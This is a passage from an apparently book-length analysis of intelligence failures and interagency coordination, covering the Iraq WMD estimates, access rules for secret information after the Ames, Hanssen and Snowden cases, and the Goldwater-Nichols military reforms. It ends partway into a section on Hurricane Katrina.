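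Starting assumptions matter just as much. An analyst who already thinks the odds are 9 to 1 needs only one such report to reach 27 to 1. The agencies had reason to be suspicious, because after the 1991 war they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was far larger than they had thought. But some analysts counted the lack of evidence as a sign of deception. One CIA memorandum said years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed that the mobile units were "well hidden". If finding a unit would have made the program more likely, failing to find one after years of searching should have made it at least slightly less likely.

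The mistake also affected judgments on other subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst said he and his colleagues had been starting to think that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons program. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

### The aluminum tubes

In early 2001, U.S. intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes were a good test of the normal process for checking intelligence, because the agencies had samples and could measure them.

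The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center sided with the CIA. Its analysts, the government's experts on conventional weapons, considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the center's two main rocket analysts said they had not received its reports. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

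The quantity and price of the tubes should also have made the CIA cautious. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department noted that no country seeking a bomb had ever operated so many. The October estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a similar tube with looser specifications.

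The estimate stated that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but those agencies relied on different evidence. The CIA and DIA would not have reached this conclusion without the aluminum tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other purchases, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion itself. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view that the other evidence was too weak without them would have had no case left. Counting agencies hid this problem because each counted equally, regardless of how much it knew about centrifuges.

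### Uranium from Niger

A foreign intelligence service told the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. Vice President Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract but thought an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss uranium in 1999.

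In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. The State Department passed them to part of the CIA, which neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters. That month, State's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that it doubted the documents were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for several months, and in January 2003 they answered a question from the country's top military officer without mentioning the doubts.

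On January 28 President Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The CIA had reviewed the speech, and nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove the line. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it quickly saw that they were forgeries. They had faulty letterheads and wrong job titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In April the CIA withdrew the original reports after concluding that they were based on the forgeries.

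This failure was simpler than the dispute over the tubes. Checking the date required only a calendar, but for months nobody at the CIA took responsibility for examining the papers. Here, too, the false report had spread through the official system.

### Did political pressure change the answers?

The Robb-Silberman Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment. All the analysts it questioned denied that this had happened, and a CIA official responsible for investigating such complaints reached the same conclusion. The commission blamed the errors about Iraq's weapons on poor intelligence collection, untested assumptions and a failure to admit how little the agencies knew.

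Critics noted that the president had limited the inquiry. Media Matters (2006) quotes the commissioners as saying they were "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, and adds that some senior intelligence officials disputed their finding about pressure. The commission could therefore explain much about how analysts reached their conclusions, but it did not settle whether officials later exaggerated them.

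The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that political pressure must have pushed analysts toward more threatening judgments. It cited the combination of the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed of the October estimate, the many dissents in that estimate and the Pentagon's separate intelligence operation, but conceded that these were not proof.

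Some of these signs of pressure are weaker than they look. The deadline came from a senator, and the dissents show that at least some agencies felt free to disagree. The dates are better evidence that pressure was not the main cause. Analysts began raising their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before President Bush took office, and the CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges well before the autumn of 2002.

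But analysts may not notice pressure, or may not want to admit that it affected them. An Energy Department analyst denied there had been any pressure, yet also said that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its program. CIA weapons analysts described managers who rewarded agreement with the prevailing view. The approaching war may therefore have discouraged people from reopening a mistaken judgment, even if it did not cause the mistake.

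### What to ask about an unvetted report

How much checking a report needs depends on what a leader wants to do with it. In the ferry case, an official could reasonably use an unvetted report to post two more guards at the terminal, because a false alarm would cost little. An invasion is far more costly and cannot be undone. Before relying on such a report for a major decision, a leader should ask:

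1. Who has spoken to the source, and what does he gain if we believe him? If our own officers have not met him, what have they done to check that he was where he says he was?
2. How many people does this information ultimately come from? If two foreign services agree, could they have the same source?
3. Has anyone withdrawn or questioned an earlier report from this source? The officers who handle the source should answer in the same room as the analysts who rely on him.
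4. Which agency knows most about this subject, and does it agree? If several agencies reach the same conclusion, do they accept one another's reasons?
5. What would we expect to see if the report were false, and has anyone looked for it?
6. If we ignored this report completely, what evidence would we have left?

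## Deciding who may see secret information

Analysts outside the CIA relied on Curveball without seeing the messages about his odd behavior. They could have judged his reports better with fuller access, but every additional reader makes it more likely that a secret will get out.

A rule on access to secret information must start from one of two presumptions. Under "need to know", the reader has to justify access, whereas under "need to share", the holder must pass information on unless there is a reason to withhold it. The choice matters most for the many reports that nobody argues about, because their holders pass them on only under "need to share".

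### The case for compartments

In April 1985 Aldrich Ames, who ran the CIA branch that checked Soviet operations for signs of betrayal, offered his services to the KGB for $50,000. He carried several pounds of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags and handed them over on June 13, identifying more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) attributes the loss of nearly all the CIA's Soviet agents, ten of whom were executed, to the failure to stop him.

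In January 1986 the CIA sharply cut the number of people who could see its new Soviet cases, and within a few months those cases seemed to be surviving. This suggests restricting access can work even when nobody knows who the traitor is. The evidence is limited, because the traitor, Aldrich Ames, moved to Rome later that year. The improvement also led some officials to believe the problem had gone away, and the FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994.

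A short list of readers also makes a traitor easier to find. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team identified 198 CIA employees with access to the betrayed cases and chose 29, including Ames, for closer attention. A list of half a million names would have been almost useless. Even with 198, the team had to interview people to find out who had seen what. The committee recommended that the CIA keep an automated record of each employee's access.

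Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. Ames betrayed some of the same sources. While assigned to a criminal squad in New York, Hanssen spent hours in a file room reading about Soviet espionage. Later he browsed the FBI's case database, where his ordinary permissions gave him access to thousands of documents unrelated to his work. Senser (2002), who ran the FBI's security program, told senators that Hanssen had compromised about 6,000 pages on some 26 diskettes, much of it from that database. Agents could have restricted access to their files, but Route Fifty's *The trick to security* (2002) reports that they did not bother because the system was awkward and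 their training was poor.

A strict need-to-know rule would have hampered Hanssen more than Ames. Hanssen had no work-related reason to be in the New York file room, but Ames's job was to review Soviet operations, so he would still have seen many of them. The CIA would have had to move him to another post to stop him. Its counterintelligence staff had recommended that before he began spying, because he planned to marry a foreign citizen, but nobody acted on the recommendation.

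### The case for wide access

The need-to-know principle assumes that the holder of a report can predict who will need it. In the ferry case, the officer who reported the wire transfer had never heard of the boathouse, so he could not have known to put the city police on his list of readers. The 9/11 Commission made this argument when it called for a "need-to-share" culture. The cables on the September 11 hijackers only partly support this argument, because dozens of people at the CIA read them and did nothing.

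The hunt for Ames is a less familiar example, in which secrecy helped to protect a spy. In April 1991 a CIA examiner gave him a polygraph test without having seen a background investigation that reached the security office the same day. In it, one colleague said Ames had paid cash for a house worth over $500,000, and another said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. Ames passed at a second session, and the investigators put his case on hold that autumn. The FBI's Washington field office had records of many meetings with a Soviet diplomat that Ames had never reported, but nobody reviewed those records until 1992.

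The investigators told few people, mainly because they feared alerting the spy. But a polygraph examiner who knew about the house could have asked about it. The best argument for wide access therefore supports sharing information with particular people whom the holder has overlooked, much more than it supports opening a file to everyone with a clearance.

### The swing after 2001

On October 10, 2001, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI lifted need-to-know restrictions on highly sensitive information, according to Time's *FBI Blundering Didn't Stop with Hanssen*. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, explains that the restrictions had hindered the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The commission accepted that lifting them might make operational sense, but objected that managers had hardly consulted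 the FBI's security staff. As a result, people throughout the Bureau could read material from intelligence warrants without labels showing its source, although the law tightly limited its use in criminal cases.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence then made sharing the official presumption. Its *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community* (2009) gives agencies a "responsibility to provide" what they hold and tells them to presume that an authorized colleague who asks for a record needs it. Three large leaks later led the government to tighten access again.

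| Leaker | Job | People with similar access | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Estimates for the secret-level network ranged from about 500,000 to 3 million | The State Department took its cable database off the network; a 2011 executive order required agencies to set up insider threat programs |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor and systems administrator for the NSA | The NSA had about 1,000 systems administrators | The NSA said it would cut their number by 90 percent and require two people for some tasks |
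| Jack Teixeira, 2023 | Computer technician in the Air National Guard | No public count | The Pentagon tightened control of secure rooms; the Air Force disciplined 15 people |

Manning's leak is the clearest case against wide access. The State Department had opened its cables to military users as part of the push to share information, and Manning copied about 250,000 of them for WikiLeaks. But the number of people with access is a poor guide to how much damage a leak does. The general who led the Pentagon's review of Manning's leak testified that he knew of nobody killed in reprisal for it, whereas Ames, one of only 198 people with access to the secrets he betrayed, caused the deaths of several agents.

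Snowden and Teixeira got much of their access by looking after computer systems. A rule about who may read secret information will miss such people if it covers only analysts and officials. Teixeira's superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, so his case was largely a failure of supervision.

### Leaks and rule changes since 2025

On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested a CIA contractor, a systems developer with a top secret clearance. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) quotes an official who alleges that he "reached far outside his own duties" for secrets and gave them to a romantic partner, who published them. *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites investigators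 who say at least five of her 2026 articles mirrored classified reports. No court has tested these claims, but if they are true, he is another technical employee who could open files his work did not require.

In June 2025, a former CIA analyst received a 37-month sentence for leaking documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. In May of that year, the FBI arrested a Defense Intelligence Agency employee who worked in the division that looks for insider threats. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied secrets onto a notepad to give to a foreign government, a method that leaves no record of a download.

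Even when access to a database is restricted, senior officials can also disclose secrets accidentally through messages on their phones. In March 2025 the national security adviser mistakenly added a magazine editor to a chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in which cabinet members discussed imminent strikes in Yemen.

The United States loosened some of its rules on sharing information in 2025 and tightened others. An executive order in March directed agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and to review whether they classified too much. In July, the director of national intelligence reportedly barred agencies from sharing information about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks even with the closest American allies.

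### How many readers are too many?

Suppose each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking a report in any year, and that readers act independently. The chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

If each person with access to a secret independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1 percent with 1,000 readers and over 99 percent with 500,000. The larger group would average five leaks a year.

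The benefit of extra readers grows much more slowly. Suppose the first 1,000 include most of the relevant specialists, so there is already a 60 percent chance that someone will recognize what the report means. All the numbers in this table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Readers | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that someone recognizes the report's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% |
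| 10,000 | 10% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 74% |
| 500,000 | 99% | 75% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 readers adds 10 percentage points to the chance that someone recognizes the report's meaning and about 8.5 points to the chance of a leak. This is worth doing if missing the meaning would cause at least 0.85 times as much harm as a leak. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 readers is worth doing only if a miss would be more than 13 times as harmful as a leak, and going from 100,000 to 500,000 only if it would be more than 36 times as harmful. Even 500,000 readers might be justified if a leak would embarrass the landlord in the ferry case and a miss could mean a bombing, but 10,000 may be too many if a leak would get an agent shot.

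The model treats all readers alike, which makes small groups look safer than they are. Ames and Hanssen were both specialists in Soviet intelligence and would have been among the first 1,000 readers. The model also leaves out how much each reader can take. Giving 10,000 people access to one subject each is much safer than giving them all access to everything.

Some leaks do more harm than others. A government learns of a published secret almost at once, but the KGB used Ames's information while the CIA was still looking for other explanations. Some disclosures also benefit the public. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it.

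Finally, the 1 in 100,000 figure rises with poor supervision and falls with good auditing. A hacker can also steal a loyal reader's password, and an AI agent on a classified network would count as a reader too.

### Tools between secrecy and open access

**Originator control**, which American agencies mark ORCON, lets the agency that produced a report decide who else receives it. Recipients must ask before forwarding or quoting it. According to ODNI's *ICPG 710.1*, the aim is for the originator to keep "knowledge, supervision, and control" of distribution. Under an older rule in the CIA's *Security Controls on the Dissemination of Intelligence Information*, even a document without a control marking needed permission before it could go to a third agency in its original form.

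Originator control encourages agencies to share reports that they would otherwise keep to themselves. But the originator may be a rival of the agency requesting a report, and may not understand why that agency needs it. The CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* describes the marking as a subject of "special concern" since it took effect in October 1975. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* adds that local interpretations of the rules have led to inconsistent decisions about access. To speed up such decisions, ODNI's *ICD 710* requires every intelligence product to end with a contact point. This should be a duty desk, since an individual analyst may be off duty when a request arrives.

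Under the third-party rule, if Germany gives the United States a report, the Americans may not pass it to France without German permission. Without this rule, many services would share less because they could not know who would read their reports. But the rule can block a warning when time is short, and it can hide that two allies are repeating the same source. Agencies can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance what they may pass on when lives are at risk. ODNI's 2009 directive already instructs American agencies to seek terms from foreign suppliers that allow them to share the information with one another.

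A **tearline** is a version of a report written for wider release, traditionally placed below a line where the reader could tear the page. It gives the useful facts and leaves out how the agency got them. In the ferry case, the agency might use a tearline to tell the city police to look for a recent tenant near the terminal who has a cousin in a militant group, without mentioning the intercepted transfer. The Director of Central Intelligence told originators to "write for the consumer" while protecting their sources. But a reader who knows nothing about a source cannot judge how reliable it is. Giving each source a neutral number would at least let readers see when three tearlines come from the same source.

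A searchable index can show that a record exists without revealing its contents. Under ODNI's 2009 directive, each entry must include enough detail for a searcher to judge whether the record is relevant, along with instructions for requesting it. A senior official called a steward then weighs the risk of releasing the record against the risk of refusing, including the risk that analysts will reach a wrong conclusion without it. An agency can ask to leave a record out of the index if revealing that it exists would endanger a source.

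An index would have helped only a little in the ferry case, because someone would still have had to think of searching it. The city police could not have searched it, since the directive covers only authorized staff of the intelligence agencies. The directive also does not apply to purely law enforcement information, so the landlord's call might have been left out of the index.

**Access logs** record who opened what. The FBI's database could produce them while Hanssen was using it, but the Bureau reviewed them only after someone alleged wrongdoing. Hanssen often searched for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation, and the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs thought that an auditing program would surely have detected these searches. Logs are more often used as evidence after a leak, as in the October 2026 case. To catch a leaker earlier, an agency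 needs people to review the logs, and the 2009 directive allows it to limit the number of readers to what its auditors can handle.

A requester who is refused information can appeal. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) gives the information's steward 10 business days to refuse a request in writing, with specific reasons. A review board in the requester's agency then has five days to consult the requester, after which it can dispute the refusal with the steward's board. If the two boards can't settle the matter within seven days, they have three more to send it to the director of national intelligence, whose staff can take another 15 to prepare the file.

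These deadlines total 40 business days, or eight weeks, and the director has no deadline. Requesters can ask for a faster review when lives are at risk, but the guidance commits officials only to trying to decide "as soon as possible". An access rule for warnings should instead set a deadline in hours and name the duty officer who decides.

The review boards also help with a weakness of the index, which omits some records. Board members normally have clearance for every record, so they can request an unlisted one for a colleague who does not know it exists. Because this very small group has such wide access, the agency should check its members' access logs first.

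## Putting rival military services under one command

The American armed services argued for more than 40 years about who should command the response to a threat, until Congress passed the Goldwater–Nichols Act in 1986. Reformers often cite the Act as proof that a law can make rival organizations work together.

### How the services stayed separate

During World War II the heads of the services sat on a committee called the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When the other members seemed ready to divert steel from battleships to escort vessels and landing craft, Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's chief, replied that the committee was "not a voting organization" on matters involving the Navy's interests. Locher (2001) tells this story in *Has It Worked?*, his history of the Goldwater-Nichols Act. As a Senate staff member he led the work that produced the Act, so he knows the subject well but has a stake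 in whether it is judged a success.

In 1947 Congress put a secretary of defense over the services but gave him little power. The Navy and Marine Corps feared losing their aviation and land missions, and members of Congress could bargain more easily with a divided military over bases and shipyards. This fits Zegart's argument that existing agencies weaken new ones from the start. In 1958 Congress removed the service chiefs from the chain of command for operations. It gave full command to the regional commanders, each of whom leads forces from several services in one part of the world, but the services never fully complied.

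The separation between the services affected planning, buying and fighting. A planning paper went through five levels of review, and each service could in effect veto it at any level. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, called the resulting advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". The services bought radios and refueling equipment that did not work with one another's. Regional commanders had trouble controlling the senior officers under them because those officers' service chiefs in Washington protected them.

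### Iran, April 1980

On April 24, 1980, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* for a landing site in Iran called Desert One, where they were to refuel from transport planes before a raid to free 53 American hostages in Tehran. The plan needed six working helicopters at that point. Only five were fit to continue, so the commanders called off the raid. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

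Locher blames the failure at Desert One on the separation of the services. He quotes the senior officer there, who remembered incompatible radios, no agreed plan and four commanders without visible identification. He adds that the units trained separately and first met in Iran.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six officers under the retired admiral James Holloway, contradicts that last claim. It describes several joint exercises, including one with two transports and four helicopters less than two weeks before the raid. But the whole force never rehearsed the final plan together.

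The choice of pilots looks more like a result of service boundaries. The planners began with a Navy minesweeping squadron, added Marines and replaced the slower learners in December. The Air Force had 96 pilots currently trained in long-range flight and aerial refueling on similar helicopters. Holloway's group thought a mixed team would have been ready sooner, but found no reason to believe that other crews would have done better on the night of the mission.

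Secrecy probably did more damage. The planners kept the weather forecasters away from the pilots and sent the forecasts through an intelligence officer, so the pilots did not expect the clouds of suspended dust they met over Iran. One pilot, whose instruments were failing, turned back about 25 minutes before he would have reached clear air, and the mission ended up one helicopter short of the six it needed. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather ahead. The crew of the leading transport plane knew, but radio silence rules kept them from telling him.

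The same group concluded that better command at Desert One would not have changed the outcome. Its strongest criticism was that the Joint Chiefs had to create a headquarters, a staff and a force from nothing. The group's members were senior officers appointed by the chiefs and may have been gentle with them, but other readers drew harsh conclusions from the same evidence. A government memorandum published by the State Department called the implications for the chiefs' ability to plan such raids "devastating".

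### Beirut and Grenada, October 1983

On October 23, 1983, a bomb destroyed the headquarters of a Marine battalion on peacekeeping duty at Beirut airport. The Department of Defense commission that investigated the bombing counted 241 American military dead.

Orders from Washington passed through four headquarters before they reached the Marine commander ashore. According to *Operational Chain of Command*, a part of the commission's report, officers at these headquarters thought it would be improper to tell him how to protect his own force. Senior officers visited, but none of the visits led to a recommendation on security. After an earlier bombing of the American embassy, the European Command had sent a team to Beirut to check how well another American military office was protected against terrorist attack, but nobody asked the team to check the Marines as well.

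This gap lay within a single chain of command, and it came more from deference than from rivalry. President Reagan offered another explanation in remarks published by the Reagan Library (1983), agreeing with the commission that tradition and training had left American forces poorly equipped to deal with state-sponsored terrorism. That may explain why the Marines' defenses were weak, but somebody in the chain already knew how to check them, as the European Command's own team shows.

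Two days after the bombing, American forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada to rescue American students and remove a new military government. They succeeded, but 19 Americans were killed and 116 wounded. *Operation Urgent Fury*, an official history (Cole, 1997), describes soldiers who could see Navy ships but could not ask them for fire support because their radios were incompatible. On October 27, a liaison team that lacked the Army's communications instructions failed to coordinate an air strike with the Army, and Navy jets hit an Army headquarters, wounding 17 soldiers.

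The commanders had divided the island between the Army and the Marines, and the admiral in charge had a naval staff with little experience of large ground operations. Major General Norman Schwarzkopf, whom the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent to advise him, had to commandeer Marine helicopters so that Army Rangers could reach a group of students. Haste and secrecy also contributed. The chairman said they had planned the operation in about 48 hours. To save time and keep the plan secret, the regional commander bypassed a headquarters in Florida that already had officers from all the services.

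In a popular story about Grenada, American troops under fire could not reach anyone by radio, so one of them used a credit card to telephone Fort Bragg, in North Carolina, and ask for support. Accounts differ about who called. We Are The Mighty's *That time a soldier used a payphone to call in artillery support* says the caller's identity is lost, but cites the Navy SEALs Museum, which places him among SEALs, the Navy's commandos, in the governor's mansion. Small Wars Journal's *An Airborne Thanksgiving* also says the SEALs called Fort Bragg by landline and directed Air Force gunships. According to Coffee or Die, the callers in the 1986 film *Heartbreak Ridge* are Marines.

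Cole confirms that SEALs were trapped while trying to rescue the governor-general, so a call from his house is plausible. A named caller or an entry in the duty log at Fort Bragg would settle whether it was made. Even a confirmed call would not prove that the services had bought incompatible radios, since a radio can also break or run out of power. The Army's failure to reach the ships by radio is much better evidence of incompatibility.

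### What the Act changed

General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 1982 that he had tried and failed to reform the system from inside. The Navy, the Marine Corps and eventually the whole Pentagon opposed a new law, and the fight lasted more than four years. The resulting Act relied mainly on three mechanisms.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary of defense. He no longer needs the agreement of the service chiefs before he gives advice, and the Joint Staff works for him alone. A chief who disagrees can have his opinion submitted with the chairman's. The president can therefore hear a clear recommendation and the objections to it. Before the act, he might have heard only what every service could accept.

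The Act also set the chain of command for operations, which now runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the regional commander. The services still supply the forces, but the commander can organize them as he sees fit, choose his staff, and suspend subordinates. The services can no longer move units into or out of his region without his approval. In Beirut, investigators found 31 units that had arrived without the European commander's knowledge. Under the new chain of command, he would have known they were there, though it could not have made him inspect the Marines' defenses.

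Finally, the Act normally required officers to complete a full tour in a joint post, outside their own service, before promotion to general or admiral. The secretary of defense can waive the rule for some officers, such as doctors and chaplains. Congress also told the services that officers on the Joint Staff should, as a group, be promoted at least as often as those on the services' own headquarters staffs.

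### Why the promotion rule worked

Before 1986, naval officers called joint duty the "kiss of death". An officer on a joint staff knew that his own service was monitoring his loyalty and would decide his next promotion. General George Crist, who led the command for the Middle East, testified that nobody had volunteered for any of the thousand posts on his staff.

An invented example shows why appeals to cooperate achieved so little. Suppose a colonel has a 5 percent chance of becoming a general if he stays within his service and 2 percent if he takes a joint post. However much he believes in cooperation, taking the joint post cuts his chance by more than half. Under the new rule, his chance is close to zero without a joint tour and perhaps 4 percent with one, so he applies for the post even if he cares only about his career.

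The rule also changed the services' incentives. A service that sent only its weakest officers to joint staffs could not promote its favorites. This is good evidence for Sales's view that agencies share more when their people benefit from sharing, because the earlier laws had changed the organization chart but not what officers gained.

Locher still gave the department only a C+ for managing joint officers. He thought it had been indifferent to the rules and credited the improvement to officers who saw joint experience as good for their careers, which is how the rule should work. But promotion incentives may not explain all of the improvement, since a 1987 law also required war colleges to teach joint doctrine, according to Federal News Network. An officer can also serve a joint tour only to qualify for promotion, then return to a service that still controls most of his career.

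### Panama and the Gulf War

According to Chiarelli, both critics and supporters of the Goldwater-Nichols Act credited it with improving joint operations, and pointed to the successful invasion of Panama in December 1989 and the war that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991. Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the Gulf War, told senators that the Act had given him very clear lines of authority. He could compare this with Grenada, where he had been an adviser and had to improvise.

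Much else had changed between Grenada and these wars. In Panama, nearly half of the roughly 27,000 American troops were already stationed in the country, and commanders had been planning for well over a year. In the Gulf, they had more than five months to bring in over 500,000 troops through modern Saudi ports and airfields. The services had also spent the 1980s buying new weapons and improving their training. Congress created a Special Operations Command in 1987, another reform, which helped with raids and rescues. The Department of Defense's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) lists the command's creation among the lessons of Desert One.

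Some old problems remained under the new chain of command because the services still used equipment they had bought years earlier. During the Gulf War, the Navy's carriers could not receive the daily list of air missions electronically, so aircraft had to fly copies out to them.

The Act probably helped, because it removed an obstacle that commanders had complained about for decades, but two wins against much weaker opponents cannot show how much. Wills (2024), in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?*, writes that the Act's record looked good in the 1990s but has looked worse since 2001. Locher gave it As for military advice, the regional commanders and operations, but Ds for the use of resources and for management. Since he helped create the law, his low grades are more persuasive than his high ones.

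### The case for rivalry

Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Cote, two scholars at MIT, have argued that competition among the services produces better weapons and franker advice. Their main example is Polaris, the first American missile for submarines.

In the early 1950s the Air Force had most of the nuclear mission and its funding, and the Navy wanted a share. The Navy first had to join the Army in developing Jupiter, a large missile whose liquid fuel would have been dangerous aboard ship, but in 1956 it won permission to build Polaris, a smaller missile with solid fuel. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. To win support, naval officers pointed out that the Soviet Union could attack bombers on their airfields but would struggle to find a submarine. Civilian leaders thus learned about a weakness in the Air Force's plans from the Navy, which had the most reason to raise it.

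Rivalry may not have been the only cause of the Polaris program. Many naval officers disliked the program because it might take money from other ships, and the Soviet satellite launches of 1957 made Congress more willing to spend. The same rivalry led the Army and Air Force to develop two similar missiles, Jupiter and Thor. The benefit of rivalry, like that of any overlap between agencies, depends on whether the competitors try different solutions.

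The case against joint control is stronger for buying weapons than for commanding forces. Two services can compete to design a missile and still obey one commander in a war. Sapolsky worried that services that must agree will protect one another's programs instead of criticizing them. Locher nearly confirmed this when he complained that a joint council on weapons requirements had "rubber-stamped the services' choices". The Goldwater-Nichols Act may also have weakened strategic thinking inside the services. Wills (2016), in *The Effect of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 on Naval Strategy, 1987–1994*, argues that the Act damaged the Navy's ability to plan for threats that spread beyond one region.

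Some critics fear a chairman so influential that civilians cannot challenge him, the reverse of the old problem. John Lehman, a former Navy secretary, compared the new Joint Staff to the old German general staff. Locher rejected the broader charge but agreed that the staff had become much more capable than the defense secretary's civilian office.

### Copying the Act for civilian agencies

Reformers have wanted a civilian version since at least the September 11 attacks. In 2007 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to develop a group of national security professionals with experience outside their own departments. A year later the Project on National Security Reform, which Locher led, went much further and proposed a permanent interagency corps and teams that could direct work across departments. Congress did not enact the plan.

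The biggest obstacle to a civilian version of Goldwater–Nichols is that agencies such as the State Department, the FBI and the Treasury have no common superior below the president. The military services had one in the secretary of defense, who could enforce the law on all of them. One committee in each chamber of Congress handled most of the military reform, whereas a civilian law would have to pass through many committees, each protective of its own agencies.

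Promotion is also a weaker incentive for civilians, because most civil servants can keep their jobs without it, while military officers who miss promotion usually have to leave. The armed services employ enough officers to fill joint posts and classrooms while others do the daily work. A small civilian office that lends out an expert for two years may have nobody to replace her, so her manager has good reason to refuse.

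The intelligence agencies have gone furthest because they have a common overseer. Under rules that followed a 2004 law, their employees generally need experience outside their own agency to reach senior rank. Other departments could copy this without a single chain of command, but they would need money to replace staff sent to other agencies. They would also have to define each visiting employee's job in writing, which the CIA failed to do for the FBI staff in its Bin Laden Unit.

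### Changes since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, and chose Dan Caine, a retired three-star general, to succeed him. Goldwater–Nichols requires a chairman to have served as vice chairman, service chief or head of a major joint command, unless the president finds that the national interest requires an exception. Caine had held none of these posts, so Trump used the exception. The choice was lawful, but it shows that a president can set aside the Act's experience requirements when he wants to.

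In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the joint council's main process for reviewing the services' weapons requirements. This gives the services more freedom to pursue their own designs, as Sapolsky would want, but removes a check that might catch another set of incompatible radios.

The Washington Post reported that December on a Pentagon plan to cut the number of major joint commands from 11 to eight. One new headquarters would oversee the commands for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and another would cover the Americas. The annual defense bill would withhold money for the change until Congress received a detailed plan. Fewer regional boundaries would make it easier to move forces from one crisis to another. But if the existing commands remain under the new ones, orders will pass through an extra headquarters. The Marines in Beirut already had four headquarters above them.

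## Dividing authority between national and local government: Hurricane Katrina

No chain of command connects an American mayor, a governor and the president. The secretary of defense can put soldiers and sailors under one commander, but governors and mayors answer to their own voters and have their own legal powers. In a disaster, the local government therefore acts first and asks the state for help when it runs short. The governor can then ask the president to declare a disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. If the president agrees, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) supplies or pays for what the state requests.

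This works well for most disasters, because local officials know which streets flood and most storms are small enough for a state to handle. *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, a White House report quoted in *Katrina's lessons*, concluded that the system "ably handles the demands of a typical hurricane season" but has structural flaws when a catastrophe strikes. Officials need a place to work, a way to communicate and some idea of what has happened before they can ask for help, and in a catastrophe they can lose all three.

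Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. Levees failed, most of New Orleans flooded, and more than 1,500 people died, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) details who asked whom for help. Its troop figures come from the military's Northern Command and cover the whole disaster area.

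| Date | Event | National Guard | Active duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat., Aug. 27 | Forecasters expect a Category 4 or 5 hurricane to hit New Orleans; President Bush declares an emergency in Louisiana | 2,633 | – |
| Sun., Aug. 28 | Federal analysts warn that such a storm would probably leave the city under water for weeks or months | 4,091 | – |
| Mon., Aug. 29 | Katrina comes ashore and levees fail | 7,522 | – |
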